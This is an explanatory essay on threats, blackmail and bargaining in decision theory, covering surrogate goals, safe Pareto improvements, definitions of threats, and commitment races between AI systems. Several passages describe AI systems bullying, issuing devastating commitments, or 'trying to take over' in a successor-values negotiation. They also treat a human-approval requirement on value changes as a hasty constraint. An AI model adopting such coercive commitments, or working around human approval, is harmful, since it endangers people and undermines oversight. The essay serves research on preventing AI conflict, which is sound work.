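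This policy is appealing in a commitment race because the target's response does not depend on who committed first. A proposer who has irrevocably committed to keeping $6 faces the same chance of rejection as one who merely asks for it, so proposers gain nothing by rushing to commit. Yudkowsky grants that he has not derived this from first principles. He was describing a property he thinks any solution to commitment races should have.

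### Diverting threats to something harmless

Where the rule allows little yielding, the target can still try to reduce the harm it suffers when it refuses. Caspar Oesterheld suggested a way to do this in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* from the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center is a research organisation that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to the things it cares about, in the hope that threateners will target it instead of the original goals. For example, an agent might come to hate the existence of platinum spheres exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A threatener could then threaten to make such a sphere, and if the agent refused, carrying out the threat would hurt nobody.

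*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical case. Alice wants Bob to leave a local market, and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against his business unless he does. Bob has handed his decisions to an AI agent, and instructs it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as he cares about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

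In the blackmail example, the target's agent would treat some harmless act by the threatener as if it were a loss of 100. The agent would pay and refuse exactly as often as before, but the target would lose nothing, rather than 100, when the agent refuses. The threatener would still lose 1 by carrying out the threat, so a refusal policy would deter conditional threateners as well as before.

Alice has no reason to prefer burning money if Bob's agent treats the two threats alike. Bob can make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats about advertisements, but this changes how it behaves towards a threatener who has never noticed the new goal. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a way to compensate the threatener instead. The agent yields to a harmless threat as often as it would to an equally credible harmful one that costs the threatener slightly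 more to carry out. With a ratio of 1.1, for example, a harmless threat costing 10 gets the same response as a harmful one costing 11. The threatener saves a little by choosing the harmless threat, and the target does not have to offer a higher chance of payment at the same cost.

Setting this premium is difficult when the threatener knows more than the target. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models a threatener that privately knows how much it would lose from each threat, for instance in reputation. Alice might find that burning money makes her look ridiculous, and so stick with the advertisements even though both cost $100. A premium large enough to change her mind may be more than other threateners need, which would give them an extra reason to threaten Bob. Baumann wants a surrogate goal to draw threats away from what matters without making threateners better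 or worse off, and uncertainty makes it hard to do both.

Alice must also believe that the agent cares about the burnt money. Bob doesn't care about it himself, so he will regret every market his agent gives up to prevent a harmless fire. If he can override the agent when Alice makes the threat, he will, and if she foresees this, she will go back to threatening him with the advertisements. A surrogate goal is therefore another commitment that its owner will want to withdraw when someone makes a threat.

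Oesterheld and colleagues met a version of this problem when they tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They suspected that a model might give in less readily if it could see that the threat would do the user no real harm. One of their methods therefore uses separate prompts. The model first decides whether a message contains a threat against the surrogate goal, then translates any such threat into an ordinary one, and finally answers the translation without seeing the original. They compared four methods on 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally severe threat to burn money. The three-step method and fine-tuning (further training on examples) were about equally good at making the model respond the same way to both kinds of threat, and both did far better than instructing the model to adopt the goal. The three-step method had the fewest side effects in other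 situations. The tests measured consistency in written scenarios. They do not show that a real threatener would trust the model enough to change its threat.

### Improvements that need no agreement about who would win

A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Surrogate goals are an example of what *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls a safe Pareto improvement. In the paper, each player has a representative play a game on their behalf. By default, the players tell their representatives to play as well as they can. The players could instead agree to restrict the strategies their representatives consider, and to have them value outcomes differently from the players themselves. The agreement is a safe Pareto improvement if it guarantees every player a result at least as good as the default, without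 anyone having to estimate how the representatives would have played.

An ordinary compromise offers no such guarantee. A driver in Chicken who expects his opponent to swerve will turn down a coin toss, and if both drivers are that confident, no compromise will look good to both. Each also has a reason to feign that confidence.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works through an agreement that avoids this obstacle. In its version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. Swerving is always better for the second player than conceding, so he would never concede by default. The players agree to choose between the words "dare" and "swerve" as if playing the original game, and they commit beforehand to particular acts and payments for each pair of words.

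| Words chosen (first player, second player) | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player says "dare" and the second says "swerve", for instance, the second concedes and receives 3 of the first player's 8. If both say "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance that both dare and crash, and otherwise both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic problem with half the difference between payoffs, and a player who would have dared before should still dare. Each outcome is at least as good for both players as the corresponding outcome in the original game, and neither has to say which outcome he expected.

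The argument assumes that players ignore options that are always worse for them, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the scale of the payoffs. Even then, some games have no such agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding one is NP-complete under their assumptions, so no known method is fast in all cases. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments on randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made improvements considerably more common.

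### Programs that renegotiate

Even with a guarantee for all players together, a player might refuse to take part for fear that showing willingness to soften a conflict will lead the others to demand more. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) examine when players acting on their own beliefs would still take part. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. The players choose their programs independently, and their beliefs about each other may be wrong.

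Their example is a meeting with three possible times. The first slot is worth 3 to one player and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, the players don't meet and both get 0. Each player might think the other's program will probably demand its preferred slot but give way to a program that always insists. Each then submits a program that always insists on its own preferred slot, and they never meet.

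A renegotiation program starts from a default program, which might be the insistent one. It checks whether the other side's program also renegotiates, and works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise the program follows its default. The two insistent players could both propose the third slot whenever their defaults clash, and would then get 1 each.

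DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player loses nothing by renegotiating if it is certain that others will not punish it for doing so. Not punishing means that a program that does not end up renegotiating with the player responds just as it would have to the player's default program. The player's new program then gives either the old result or a better one. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who expects to do equally well either way will renegotiate.

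The players may still want different improvements, which creates a new bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome in the overlap that no other outcome there improves on. A player can safely add outcomes to its set if they help that player and raise the other's payoff no higher than the lowest payoff the other could get in any efficient outcome. (An outcome is efficient if no alternative would help one player without hurting another.) The other player has no reason to become more aggressive in response, and the paper assumes that each player is certain the other won't.

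From these assumptions they prove that, whatever programs the players would otherwise have chosen, each player is at least as willing to use an extended version of its program that accepts these further outcomes. If all players use extended versions, each gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, which for the meeting is 1. They also show that no higher payoff can be guaranteed in general, because players may still have no incentive to agree on anything better.

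### A refuser with a fallback

The blackmail example shows how much this guarantee could matter to a target, although the theorem assumes simultaneous choices and the threatener in the example moves first. The efficient outcomes are no threat, which gives both sides 0, and payment, which gives the target −10 and the threatener +20. The lowest efficient payoffs are therefore −10 for the target and 0 for the threatener. The target can offer to accept any result that gives the threatener 0 and itself at least −10. The threatener can offer to accept any result that gives the target −10 and itself at least 0. Both offers accept the result that gives the target −10 and the threatener 0, which the target could bring about by destroying what it would otherwise have paid.

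A target whose refusal failed would then lose 10 instead of 100, no more than it would lose by paying. If every threatener took part, a refuser would never do worse than a payer, however many threateners were unconditional, so it would have no reason to withdraw its policy.

But the fallback also spares the threatener its loss of 1, and that loss is why refusal deters threats. With c and f both at 0, the formula for random yielding gives a limit of 0, so any chance of payment makes a threat worthwhile. A hundred conditional threateners could make threats without risking a loss. If the target refused them all and accepted the fallback each time, it would lose 1,000 a year, as much as if it had paid everyone.

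DiGiovanni acknowledges a related flaw in the published procedure, which offers the fallback to any opponent whose program is of the right general type. An opponent therefore has little to lose by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni expects that offering the fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder will solve the problem, but says the formal details still need checking. In the example, the target would have to reserve the fallback for threateners who would have threatened it even if there were no fallback.

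### What the 2026 agenda claims

The Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026 (*Summer Update 2026*, 2026). The agenda describes safe Pareto improvements as unusually robust because they can leave each side's demands unchanged and do not require agreement on what is fair. In one example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half, while the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, both keep their demands, and if these clash, they still fight, each trying to take over, but without a doomsday device.

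Keeping demands unchanged is hard because an agent that expects conflict to do little harm may start by asking for more. DiGiovanni considers two conditions for ruling this out. Under "participation independence", an agent demands what it would have demanded if its opponent had not joined the arrangement. Under "foreknowledge independence", it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the opponent would not join. An agent that asks for 60 percent whether or not its opponent joins, but would have asked for 50 if it had known the opponent would not join, meets the first condition and fails the second. Researchers have not settled whether the second is necessary.

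The agenda also lists doubts about the 2025 proof. The proof assumes that neither side commits first. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but wants to examine it more carefully. The proof also relies on beliefs about opponents who refuse to take part, and these opponents might choose whom to press harder using crude signs, such as whether an agent renegotiates at all. Finally, each program must be able to verify how the other would have behaved in different circumstances. A surrogate goal might require less verification, since an opponent could perhaps check the change in the agent's goals directly.

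DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AI systems will probably adopt such arrangements on their own, but that they or their developers might first make hasty commitments that rule them out. For example, developers might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The timing of surrogate goals may also matter. An agent that already cares about the surrogate goal has something to lose when it decides how much to demand. If it sets its demands before adopting the goal, it may ask for more because it expects the threats to be harmless.

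### How much need for withdrawal remains

A target that can make failed refusals harmless has less reason to withdraw its policy. In the earlier case, mistaken threats raised a refuser's average loss from 2 to 6.9. The loss falls back to 2 if everyone who threatens by mistake aims at a surrogate goal and the unconditional threateners do not. It falls to 0 if the unconditional threateners also choose the easier, harmless threat.

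This protection depends on the threatener noticing the surrogate goal or running a compatible program, and threateners who disregard a refusal policy may disregard a surrogate goal too. Parfit's bomber forgot that the other man had become a threat-ignorer. He could as easily have forgotten that the man now had a horror of platinum spheres, and threatened him with the bomb anyway. The target of such a threat still has to choose between −10 and −100.

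An early commitment to ignore every proposal from a threatener also prevents the target from renegotiating, even when a new arrangement would help both sides. To renegotiate, the target would have to withdraw the commitment, or have included an exception from the start for any arrangement that leaves the threatener no better off than it would have been without the threat.

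## Which demands count as threats

Such an exception compares what the threatener gets with what it would have had without the threat. Any rule for recognising threats needs a comparison of this kind. A target with a refusal policy needs such a rule to distinguish threats from offers, warnings, hard bargaining and lawful punishment. For example, a person who ignored every sentence of the form "do this or you will regret it" would ignore his bank's warnings about missed mortgage payments and could lose his house.

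### Why payoffs are not enough

Suppose a threatener has bound itself to carry out its threat, so the target in the numerical example can only pay and lose 10 or refuse and lose 100. Compare a trader who visits a sick man to sell him medicine. Relative to being healthy and spending nothing, the man loses 10 if he buys it and 100 if he doesn't. The trader gains 20 from a sale and loses 1, the cost of his journey, if he doesn't make one. Both sides face the same payoffs as in the threat. But threateners leave a target alone if they know it always refuses, so it loses nothing, whereas traders who know the sick man never buys will stay at home, and he still loses 100.

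The two cases differ in their baseline, which is what would have happened if nobody had made a demand. The payoff table has a row for the baseline, but once a demand has been made, that row describes something that didn't happen, and somebody has to decide what to put in it. The utilities don't determine that choice, because a utility scale has no natural zero to mark where harm begins.

In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, Nesov questions whether a default outcome can distinguish blackmail from trade. In blackmail, another agent's decision leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than some default, and one of them is better for the blackmailer. In trade, the default is worse for you than the options. Nesov asks why the default should matter when the demand has already ruled it out. Yet without a default, abstaining from harm looks the same as doing good, and not blowing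 up your car would count as a "charitable gift". He suspects that "blackmail" is just what it feels like when the mind recommends not cooperating, for reasons it can't inspect. If so, the advice to ignore blackmail relies largely on an unexplained intuition about which demands to ignore.

### Harm below a default

One reader answered that the default is whatever the other person would do if he went to no trouble. Blowing up a car takes trouble, so it is a harm. Giving away food also takes trouble, so a grocer may charge for it. But a man who will pull a drowning child from a pond only for $1,000 seems to be a blackmailer, even though letting the child drown takes no trouble. People judge his demand against their expectation that he will help.

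Stuart Armstrong's *Semi-open thread: blackmail* collects borderline cases. In one, a builder agrees to make a car for £100. The contract doesn't mention the colour because both sides assume he will use black paint, which costs £1, rather than green, which costs £150. He then commits to painting the car green unless the customer, who much prefers black, pays another £10. If the default is the black car both sides expected, the customer is worse off whether or not they pay, and the demand is a threat.

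A reader of the thread gave an example in which custom alone determines whether an offer is a threat. Two partners have to do the dishes and the laundry, and the laundry is more work. If it is unclear who should do which chore, "I will do the laundry if you do the dishes" is a reasonable proposal. But if custom makes the laundry the speaker's job, "I won't do the laundry unless you do the dishes" is blackmail.

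Armstrong argues elsewhere that settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, since people can adjust their behaviour once they know what the default is. That works as long as both sides accept the same default, but they may not. When firefighters strike, for example, city hall and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public.

### Acts that would not pay if the target ignored them

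Another approach is to count a demand as a threat if the speaker would not do the harmful act knowing that the target would ignore him. This could be called the deterrence test, because it is meant to pick out the demands that a reputation for refusing can prevent. The car builder would lose £149 by using green paint instead of black, so, as one reader put it, he would have no motive to use green if the customer were a rock.

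The deterrence test is close to Parfit's distinction between threats and warnings, and it departs from ordinary usage. Suppose a newspaper has offered a baron $100,000 for a countess's letters, and he offers them to her for $50,000. Most people would call this blackmail. But if she ignores him, he will sell to the newspaper, so a reputation for refusing does not protect her. It would protect her from someone who had to pay to have the letters published. The deterrence test is more useful here than ordinary usage for deciding what to refuse.

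This definition still needs a baseline, because it must specify what an unresponsive target, or "rock", would do. Armstrong objected that defining a "rock" amounts to defining the status quo. In his example, two siblings live in a desert with their mother, who will die unless one of them stays to shade her. One sibling slips away first, knowing that the other will then feel forced to stay. If the other were literally a rock, it would shade her anyway, so the first sibling would still benefit from leaving, and leaving would not count as a threat. But if the unresponsive sibling is defined as one who leaves whatever happens, the mother would die when the first sibling left. The first sibling would then not benefit from leaving, and the same act looks like a threat.

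In the drowning child case, whether the demand for $1,000 is a threat or an offer depends on the rescuer's preferences. If he thought he could not be paid, an ordinary person would rescue the child for nothing, which makes his demand a threat, while someone who cared nothing for the child would walk on, which makes the same demand an offer. One of Nesov's readers pointed out that this gives threateners an incentive to make themselves sadistic, so that their threats look like offers. In the numerical example, the threatener's payoff for carrying out the threat would change from −1 to +1. Defenders of refusal reply that one should ask whether the threatener would have acquired such tastes if nobody gave in to people who have them. The baseline then has to include how the threatener came to have its preferences, as well as its present options.

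### Acts done because the target minds

Some of Yudkowsky's readers attribute to him the view that a threat is an act meant to lower another agent's utility. It is hard to say what "meant" covers, especially when the one acting is a program that simply runs. One reader suggested that the act must depend on the target's disliking it. By this test, someone who builds a road through a house is threatening the owner if they would have gone around it had the owner not minded, but not if they chose the route because it was the shortest.

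This definition compares the actual case with one in which the target has different preferences. As expected, it counts the demand involving the car as a threat, since an extortionist would not bother to blow up a car whose owner didn't care. But it also seems to cover a player in the Ultimatum Game who rejects $4 out of $10, because rejecting costs him $4 and he does it only because the proposer will mind. Yudkowsky recommends sometimes rejecting such offers, so by his own definition he would be recommending a policy of making threats.

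Under one possible definition, a demand is a threat only if it denies the other side what two rational players could both get by coordinating. A responder who insists on half makes no threat, because the proposer can still take the other half. But this definition uses the fair split as its baseline, and players may disagree about what is fair.

### Nozick's baseline

Philosophers faced the same problem in defining coercion. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most accounts since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay explain coercion by its effect on the victim, typically measured against a baseline. On Nozick's account, a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of an act worse for the recipient than they would be in the normal and expected course of events.

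"Expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. Suppose an owner regularly beats his slave and proposes to stop if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since the owner ought not to beat him or own him at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer to be treated as morality requires, so the proposal counts as a threat.

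Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable standard. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred what the handout calls a "subtraction baseline", which in a simple version is how the target would have fared without the proposer. The customers would have had no goods without the merchant, so he makes them an offer. By the same standard, the man at the pond also makes an offer, whatever he charges, because the drowning child would otherwise have had no rescuer.

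Defining threats by a baseline that depends on rights leads to disputes about which rights people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* raise the question of whether refusing an easy rescue violates a drowning person's rights. If it does not, a passer-by can demand an exorbitant payment for rescuing her without threatening her. Lawyers have a similar difficulty with blackmail. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) contrasts the thought that people may lawfully sell information with the popular intuition that demanding money to keep a celebrity's secret should be a crime.

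A moral baseline also can't establish whether refusing would help. It can show that the owner wrongs the slave, but if the owner will beat him whatever he does, refusing prevents nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Alan Wertheimer accepted that different baselines suit different purposes. The value of a refusal policy depends on how other people respond to it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, whereas successful bargaining gives nobody a reason to harm you. One commenter proposed making this the definition. A demand is extortion if the target does better when others know it will not respond, and trade if the target does better when others know it will. This correctly separates the threatener from the medicine trader, but applying it requires judging what people would do if they had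 different beliefs about how the target would respond.

### The seller, the tax collector and the car

The table applies four of these definitions to three cases. Most of the entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Definition | A seller demands 99.9% of a civilisation's wealth for an object that will save it | A state punishes tax evasion | A stranger demands money not to blow up your car |
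|---|---|---|---|
| Harm below a default | Offer if the default is no seller; threat if it is a fair sale | Threat if the default is public services without tax; less clearly one if it is no state | Threat if the default is an intact car |
| Would not pay if the target ignored it | Threat, but so is any firm price | Not a threat if one taxpayer ignores it; threat if they all do | Threat, unless he would enjoy the explosion |
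| Done because the target minds | Threat, but so is rejecting a mean offer | Threat, since prison deters because people dislike it | Threat, unless he would do it anyway |
| Nozick's baseline | Threat if sellers normally charge less, or ought to | Threat if the tax is unjust; not if punishing evaders is both normal and right | Threat |

The seller has no use for the object and has committed to rejecting any offer below his asking price. Both sides would gain from a sale at almost any price, so the price mainly determines how they divide the gains. The buyer could commit to paying no more than 10 percent, and a causal seller who saw this commitment would accept. Both commitments are threats by the deterrence test, because neither side would gain by holding out against an opponent it knew would never give in. Insisting on half counts as a threat for the same reason. One commenter suggested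 that each side should refuse anything worse for itself than half if half is the obvious fair division, but he conceded that nobody has a general theory of which division is fair.

At 99.9 percent, the label hardly matters. Let the civilisation's wealth be 1,000, and suppose that sellers who meet a firm buyer settle for half, except for a fraction p who never give way. A buyer that pays keeps 1. A buyer that refuses to pay more than half keeps 500(1 − p) on average, which is more than 1 unless p is above 99.8 percent. If the seller asks for 60 percent instead, paying leaves 400, and refusing is better only when p is below 20 percent. (These figures value survival in proportion to the wealth that is left. A civilisation desperate to avoid extinction would pay sooner.)

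Whether a tax demand counts as a threat depends on who counts as the target. Imprisoning one evader may cost the state more than he owes, but it deters others, so the state will punish even a man it knows will never pay. If the whole population ignored the law, prison would raise no revenue, and a state that cared only about revenue would give up. But to an individual taxpayer, the state is an unconditional threatener. If he would lose 10 by paying the tax and 100 by going to prison, he should pay, whether or not he calls the demand a threat.

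The definitions agree that an ordinary extortionist who demands money to spare a car is making a threat, because under each of them the car would be unharmed without the demand. But if the stranger loves explosions and was going to blow up the car anyway, paying saves a car the owner would otherwise have lost. In that case Nesov's "gift" is real, though the stranger has no right to sell it.

### When two sincere refusers clash

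Two agents that punish unfair demands may fight over an honest offer if they measure fairness by different formulas. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines two such AI systems. One regards any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. He gives no numbers, so the ones that follow are only illustrative.

A and B have to divide 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. If A receives x units, its utility is x. B's utility equals its share, 100 − x, up to a maximum of 50.

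The Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility over having no deal. While A has less than 50 units, giving it more does not reduce B's utility, so the product rises. Above 50 units, the product is x(100 − x), where x is A's share, and it falls as x increases. The Nash solution therefore gives each side 50 units.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks the efficient division that gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible utility. A's maximum is 100 and B's is 50, so if A gets x units, x/100 = (100 − x)/50. A therefore gets about 66.7 units and B about 33.3, which is two thirds of the maximum for each.

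Suppose A adopts the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and B adopts the Nash standard. A treats any division that gives it less than 66.7 as the result of a threat, and B does the same with any division that gives A more than 50. No division satisfies both, so both refuse and get nothing, although any division giving A between 50 and 66.7 would have left both far better off. If they swapped standards, A would ask for only 50 and B for only 33.3, and 16.7 units would be left over.

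Agreeing on what happens without a deal doesn't prevent the clash, because A and B still disagree about whether A's ability to enjoy a larger share gives it a claim to one. If the rules capped A's share at 50, the Nash solution would not change, but A's share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would fall to 50. A's claim to more therefore depends on divisions that neither side proposes. B can object that these are irrelevant, and A can reply that B gives up units it values no more than A does and still gets the same fraction of its maximum as A.

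Accepting such demands at random, rather than always refusing them, would reduce the damage. If A demands 66.7 and B regards 50 as fair, B can accept with a probability just below 50/66.7, or 75 percent. A then averages slightly less than 50 and B about 25. But A may still punish B for the rejections, since A considers its demand fair.

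## Whether threateners respond to a policy of refusal

A refusal policy deters only those threateners who adjust to it. The discussion so far has assumed that the target can estimate the share who don't adjust and treat it as fixed. But threateners can commit too, and one that sees how well it works to make threats regardless of the target's policy may commit to doing so. Whether this benefits the threatener depends on how targets treat such threateners, so each side needs a view about the other's policy to choose its own.

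### The baron and the countess

Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* presents a model that he credits to Yudkowsky. A baron has had an affair with a countess and can demand money to keep it secret. As in the numerical example, she loses 10 if she pays and 100 if he carries out his threat. He gains 10 if she pays and also loses 100 if he exposes the affair.

The countess can only pay or not pay. The baron chooses a tactic, which specifies what he will do in either case. He works out how she would respond to each tactic if she knew he had adopted it.

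| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a word | Silent | Silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveals | Pay | 10 | −10 |

He chooses blackmail. Carrying out the threat would harm him too, but that doesn't affect his choice because he expects her to pay. Armstrong points out that he could even add a promise to burn down his own palace.

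The baron wins because the countess treats his tactic as fixed and asks only how to respond, while he does not treat her decision as fixed. Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Armstrong argues that two agents cannot both hold it over each other, since each would have to be right in believing that the other takes its decision as fixed. The payoffs do not give the baron this position. If he had to treat the countess's refusal to pay as fixed, he would keep quiet, because blackmail would bring him −100 and silence 0. Armstrong also imagines the countess's brother, an archduke, announcing that he will shoot the baron if the baron blackmails her. This protects her as long as the baron treats the archduke's tactic as fixed.

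One reader asked why the countess could not have committed in advance never to respond to blackmail. Another answered that whoever commits first wins, so a commitment made after the baron's is worthless. Nesov replied that there is no "first" in precommitting. An agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation, including whether it will decide to refuse threats. When the agent makes that decision, it learns something that was already true of it, and all it can add is to tell others. A baron who reads the countess's code can therefore learn that she would refuse him, even if she has never thought about blackmail.

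The reader who had raised the question defended a weaker sense of "first". He argued that a party wins by making the other learn of its commitment before the other has decided how to respond, because someone caught unprepared will be tempted to make an exception just this once. He and Nesov turned out to agree that timing is irrelevant to an agent with a general policy that covers every case, but that this weaker sense is useful for human beings, who have to prepare themselves for particular temptations.

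Nesov's argument removes timing from the problem, but it doesn't establish which agent gives way. Even if two agents have both had fixed code since they were built, one may still be programmed to yield to the other.

### Threatener and target as programs

A later online exchange addresses that question using the payoffs from the numerical example. A newly elected mayor with dark secrets has himself hypnotised on live video never to give in to blackmail. Hypnosis in this world is unbreakable, so would-be blackmailers give up, and soon every new mayor does the same. Then, on election night, a crime boss sends the next mayor a video of himself being hypnotised to blackmail the mayor even if the mayor has been hypnotised to refuse. Being hypnotised now would guarantee the mayor a payoff of −100.

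One participant rewrote the story as a pair of programs. The boss's program outputs "threaten" or "leave alone", and the mayor's outputs "pay" or "refuse". Each program can be fixed, giving the same output whatever the other program is, or conditional, checking the other program before giving an output.

| Boss's program | Mayor's program | What happens | Mayor gets | Boss gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
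| Conditional: threatens only if the mayor would pay | Fixed: refuses | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed: threatens | Conditional: pays if the boss will threaten regardless | Threat and payment | −10 | +20 |
| Fixed: threatens | Fixed: refuses | Threat, refusal and harm | −100 | −1 |
| Conditional | Conditional | Neither program halts | – | – |

In the last case, the boss's program runs the mayor's program to predict whether the mayor would pay, and the mayor's program runs the boss's to predict whether the boss would threaten him anyway. Each program waits for the other's result, so neither ever finishes.

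The participant concluded that logic alone gives neither side an advantage, because the two outputs could just as well be called 0 and 1. If the structure of the programs proved that a target can always protect itself, swapping the labels would prove that a threatener can always get paid. The hypnotised mayor was safe because his program was fixed and the blackmailers' programs were conditional, and the boss reversed these roles.

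The payoffs are less symmetrical than the logic. Suppose every mayor is either a fixed refuser or a discriminating one, who pays bosses he can recognise as fixed and refuses all others. A conditional boss earns nothing from either kind. A fixed boss earns 20 from each discriminating mayor and loses 1 to each fixed refuser, so it pays a boss to become fixed once more than one mayor in 21 discriminates. Yet any single mayor, taking the bosses as he finds them, does better by discriminating, because he loses 10 to a fixed boss instead of 100 and nothing to the rest. If all the mayors act on this, all the bosses have reason to become fixed, and every mayor ends up paying. (This calculation is an inference from the payoffs and was not part of the exchange.)

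Real agents would notice that they were simulating each other in an endless loop, stop, and choose something. The participant guessed, with little confidence, that two very capable agents would see they were reasoning alike and settle on a compromise. He disliked where this might lead when only one agent can threaten the other, because the compromise might be that the stronger agent makes half the threats it could and the weaker one always gives in.

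### Why early commitment pays

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes what happens when neither agent has a settled policy yet and both can see the advantage of having one. He uses "consequentialist" narrowly, for agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. A causal target, for example, pays a credible threatener regardless of who created the danger. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. When two of them meet, the one whose commitment the other must take into account gets nearly everything.

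He uses "first" to mean earlier in an agent's own reasoning, not earlier in clock time. Each agent learns about others as it thinks, and a consequentialist yields at any point to the commitments it has discovered so far. Thinking hard about an opponent can therefore be a mistake, since the agent may discover a commitment and submit to it, so it does better to make its own commitment before it looks.

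Agents thus have the most reason to commit when they know the least. Kokotajlo compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game or letting a pot of money grow, and each wants to end it just before the other does. The agents would gain as a group by learning more before they commit, but each gains individually by committing early. Becoming updateless is one way to enter the race, because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, but he writes that he is now glad he could not bind himself.

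Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society and may stay rare among advanced AI systems. He answers that an AI system could make a devastating commitment by altering its code, and could convince others of it more easily than a person can. Some systems might be too strong to retaliate against, and might not expect to live among powerful equals who would punish them for showing weakness. He adds that people often threaten and fight each other where there is no government. Another objection is that an AI system foolish enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for other silly arguments for haste, and so would be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. He thinks commitment races might be a big problem, but he is not certain that they are.

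### Do competent agents race?

Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the post that races to commit first arise only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. He recommends that responders yield at random, in which case proposers gain nothing by rushing to commit.

Kokotajlo largely agreed about agents that deserve to be called rational, but he worried about the agents people will actually build. Experts asked today for a theory of rational choice will offer causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or standard game theory, all of which recommend giving in to a commitment that is already in place. He also thought that such agents would change, since any that understood commitment races would want defences against them. An agent that is confident of meeting consequentialists has a very strong reason to bully, but one that expects to meet many opponents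 with such defences has little reason to, because bullying would waste resources and might provoke the others to combine against it.

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in principle. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and he thought that everyone else who had tried had got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to generalise that reasoning or build it into a decision theory, even informally. He found it just as plausible that clever agents would race to make the best commitments they could, or that they would do some messy mixture of racing and trading.

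Anthony DiGiovanni raised a more specific objection to Kokotajlo's proposal to give an agent a near-absolute constraint against letting others exploit it. He argued that this protects the agent only from opponents who respond to its policy by doing what is then best for them. An opponent may instead reason as the agent did, conclude that it will lose bargaining power if it is willing to compromise, and adopt an equally rigid constraint. Kokotajlo pointed out that an agent that never gives in may still be greatly harmed but cannot be exploited, since exploiters by definition gain something. DiGiovanni accepted this as trivially true. He added that an opponent who carries out a costly threat need not be stupid, because it may be keeping a commitment that was a good bet when made. He expected such commitments to be rare, however, since only an agent with little to lose would want to take the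 risk.

Martín Soto argued the threatener's side in terms of fairness. When a proposer insists on keeping $6 of $10, Yudkowsky's responder gives up about 67 cents on average, compared with always accepting $4, to make the demand unprofitable. Soto's proposer uses the same tactic against the responder's standard of fairness. It checks which standard the responder is using and punishes the responder according to how far that standard is from its own. If it destroyed $1 of the responder's other property for each dollar of difference, the responder would end up with an average of $2.33 by keeping its standard and $4 by switching. Each side accepts a loss to change the other's incentives, and each can say that the other ought to adapt.

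Soto argued that whether an agent should give way depends on whether it expects its opponents to adapt to it or to wait for it to adapt. That expectation comes from the agent's earliest beliefs, which may differ between agents. A new AI system would want to be stubborn if it believed that most others were simulating it and would adapt to whatever they found.

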